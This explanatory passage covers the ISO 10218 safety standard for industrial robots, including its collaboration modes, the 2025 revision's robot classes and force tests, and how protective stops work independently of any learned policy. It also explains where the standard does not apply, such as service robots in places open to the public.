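Factories and warehouses can follow safety standards to protect workers rather than rely on a reward function. The international standard ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, chiefly robot arms, while ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the latest revision took nearly eight years and brought the requirements for robots that work alongside people into the main standard. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists three ways for people and robots to work together under ISO 10218.

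In hand-guided control, a person moves the robot directly. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. As in the braking rule for runtime filters, the robot must start to stop while the person is still at least as far away as its stopping distance plus the distance the person could walk in that time, plus an allowance for measurement error.

Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard it can be. The standard distinguishes between a brief push, which leaves the person free to move away, and clamping, which traps a hand or other body part. Slowing the arm helps most with a push, because halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. A slow arm can still crush a trapped hand, so the force itself must be limited.

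According to the automation company IDEC, the 2025 revision also divides robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and speed, and the class helps determine how strict the safety measures must be. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the revision adds a test for measuring the maximum force of Class I robots and clarifies the requirements for functional safety, which is whether protective functions work when needed.

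None of these limits depends on how the robot chose its movement. A protective stop works the same way whether the command came from a MAPPO policy, a human programmer or a software fault, and retraining the policy does not change the braking distance. The protection still depends on the sensors, the brakes and a correct assessment of the workplace. With a team of robots, that assessment has to cover how they act together, because two arms that each stay below the force limit for a brief push could still trap a person between them.

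The standard also covers only certain places. Part 1, on the robot itself, does not apply to service robots in places open to the public (iTeh Standards, *Robotics*, 2025). Part 2, on complete robot installations, does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). If a company moved the same robots from a staff-only warehouse to a shop floor with customers, the standard would no longer cover them.
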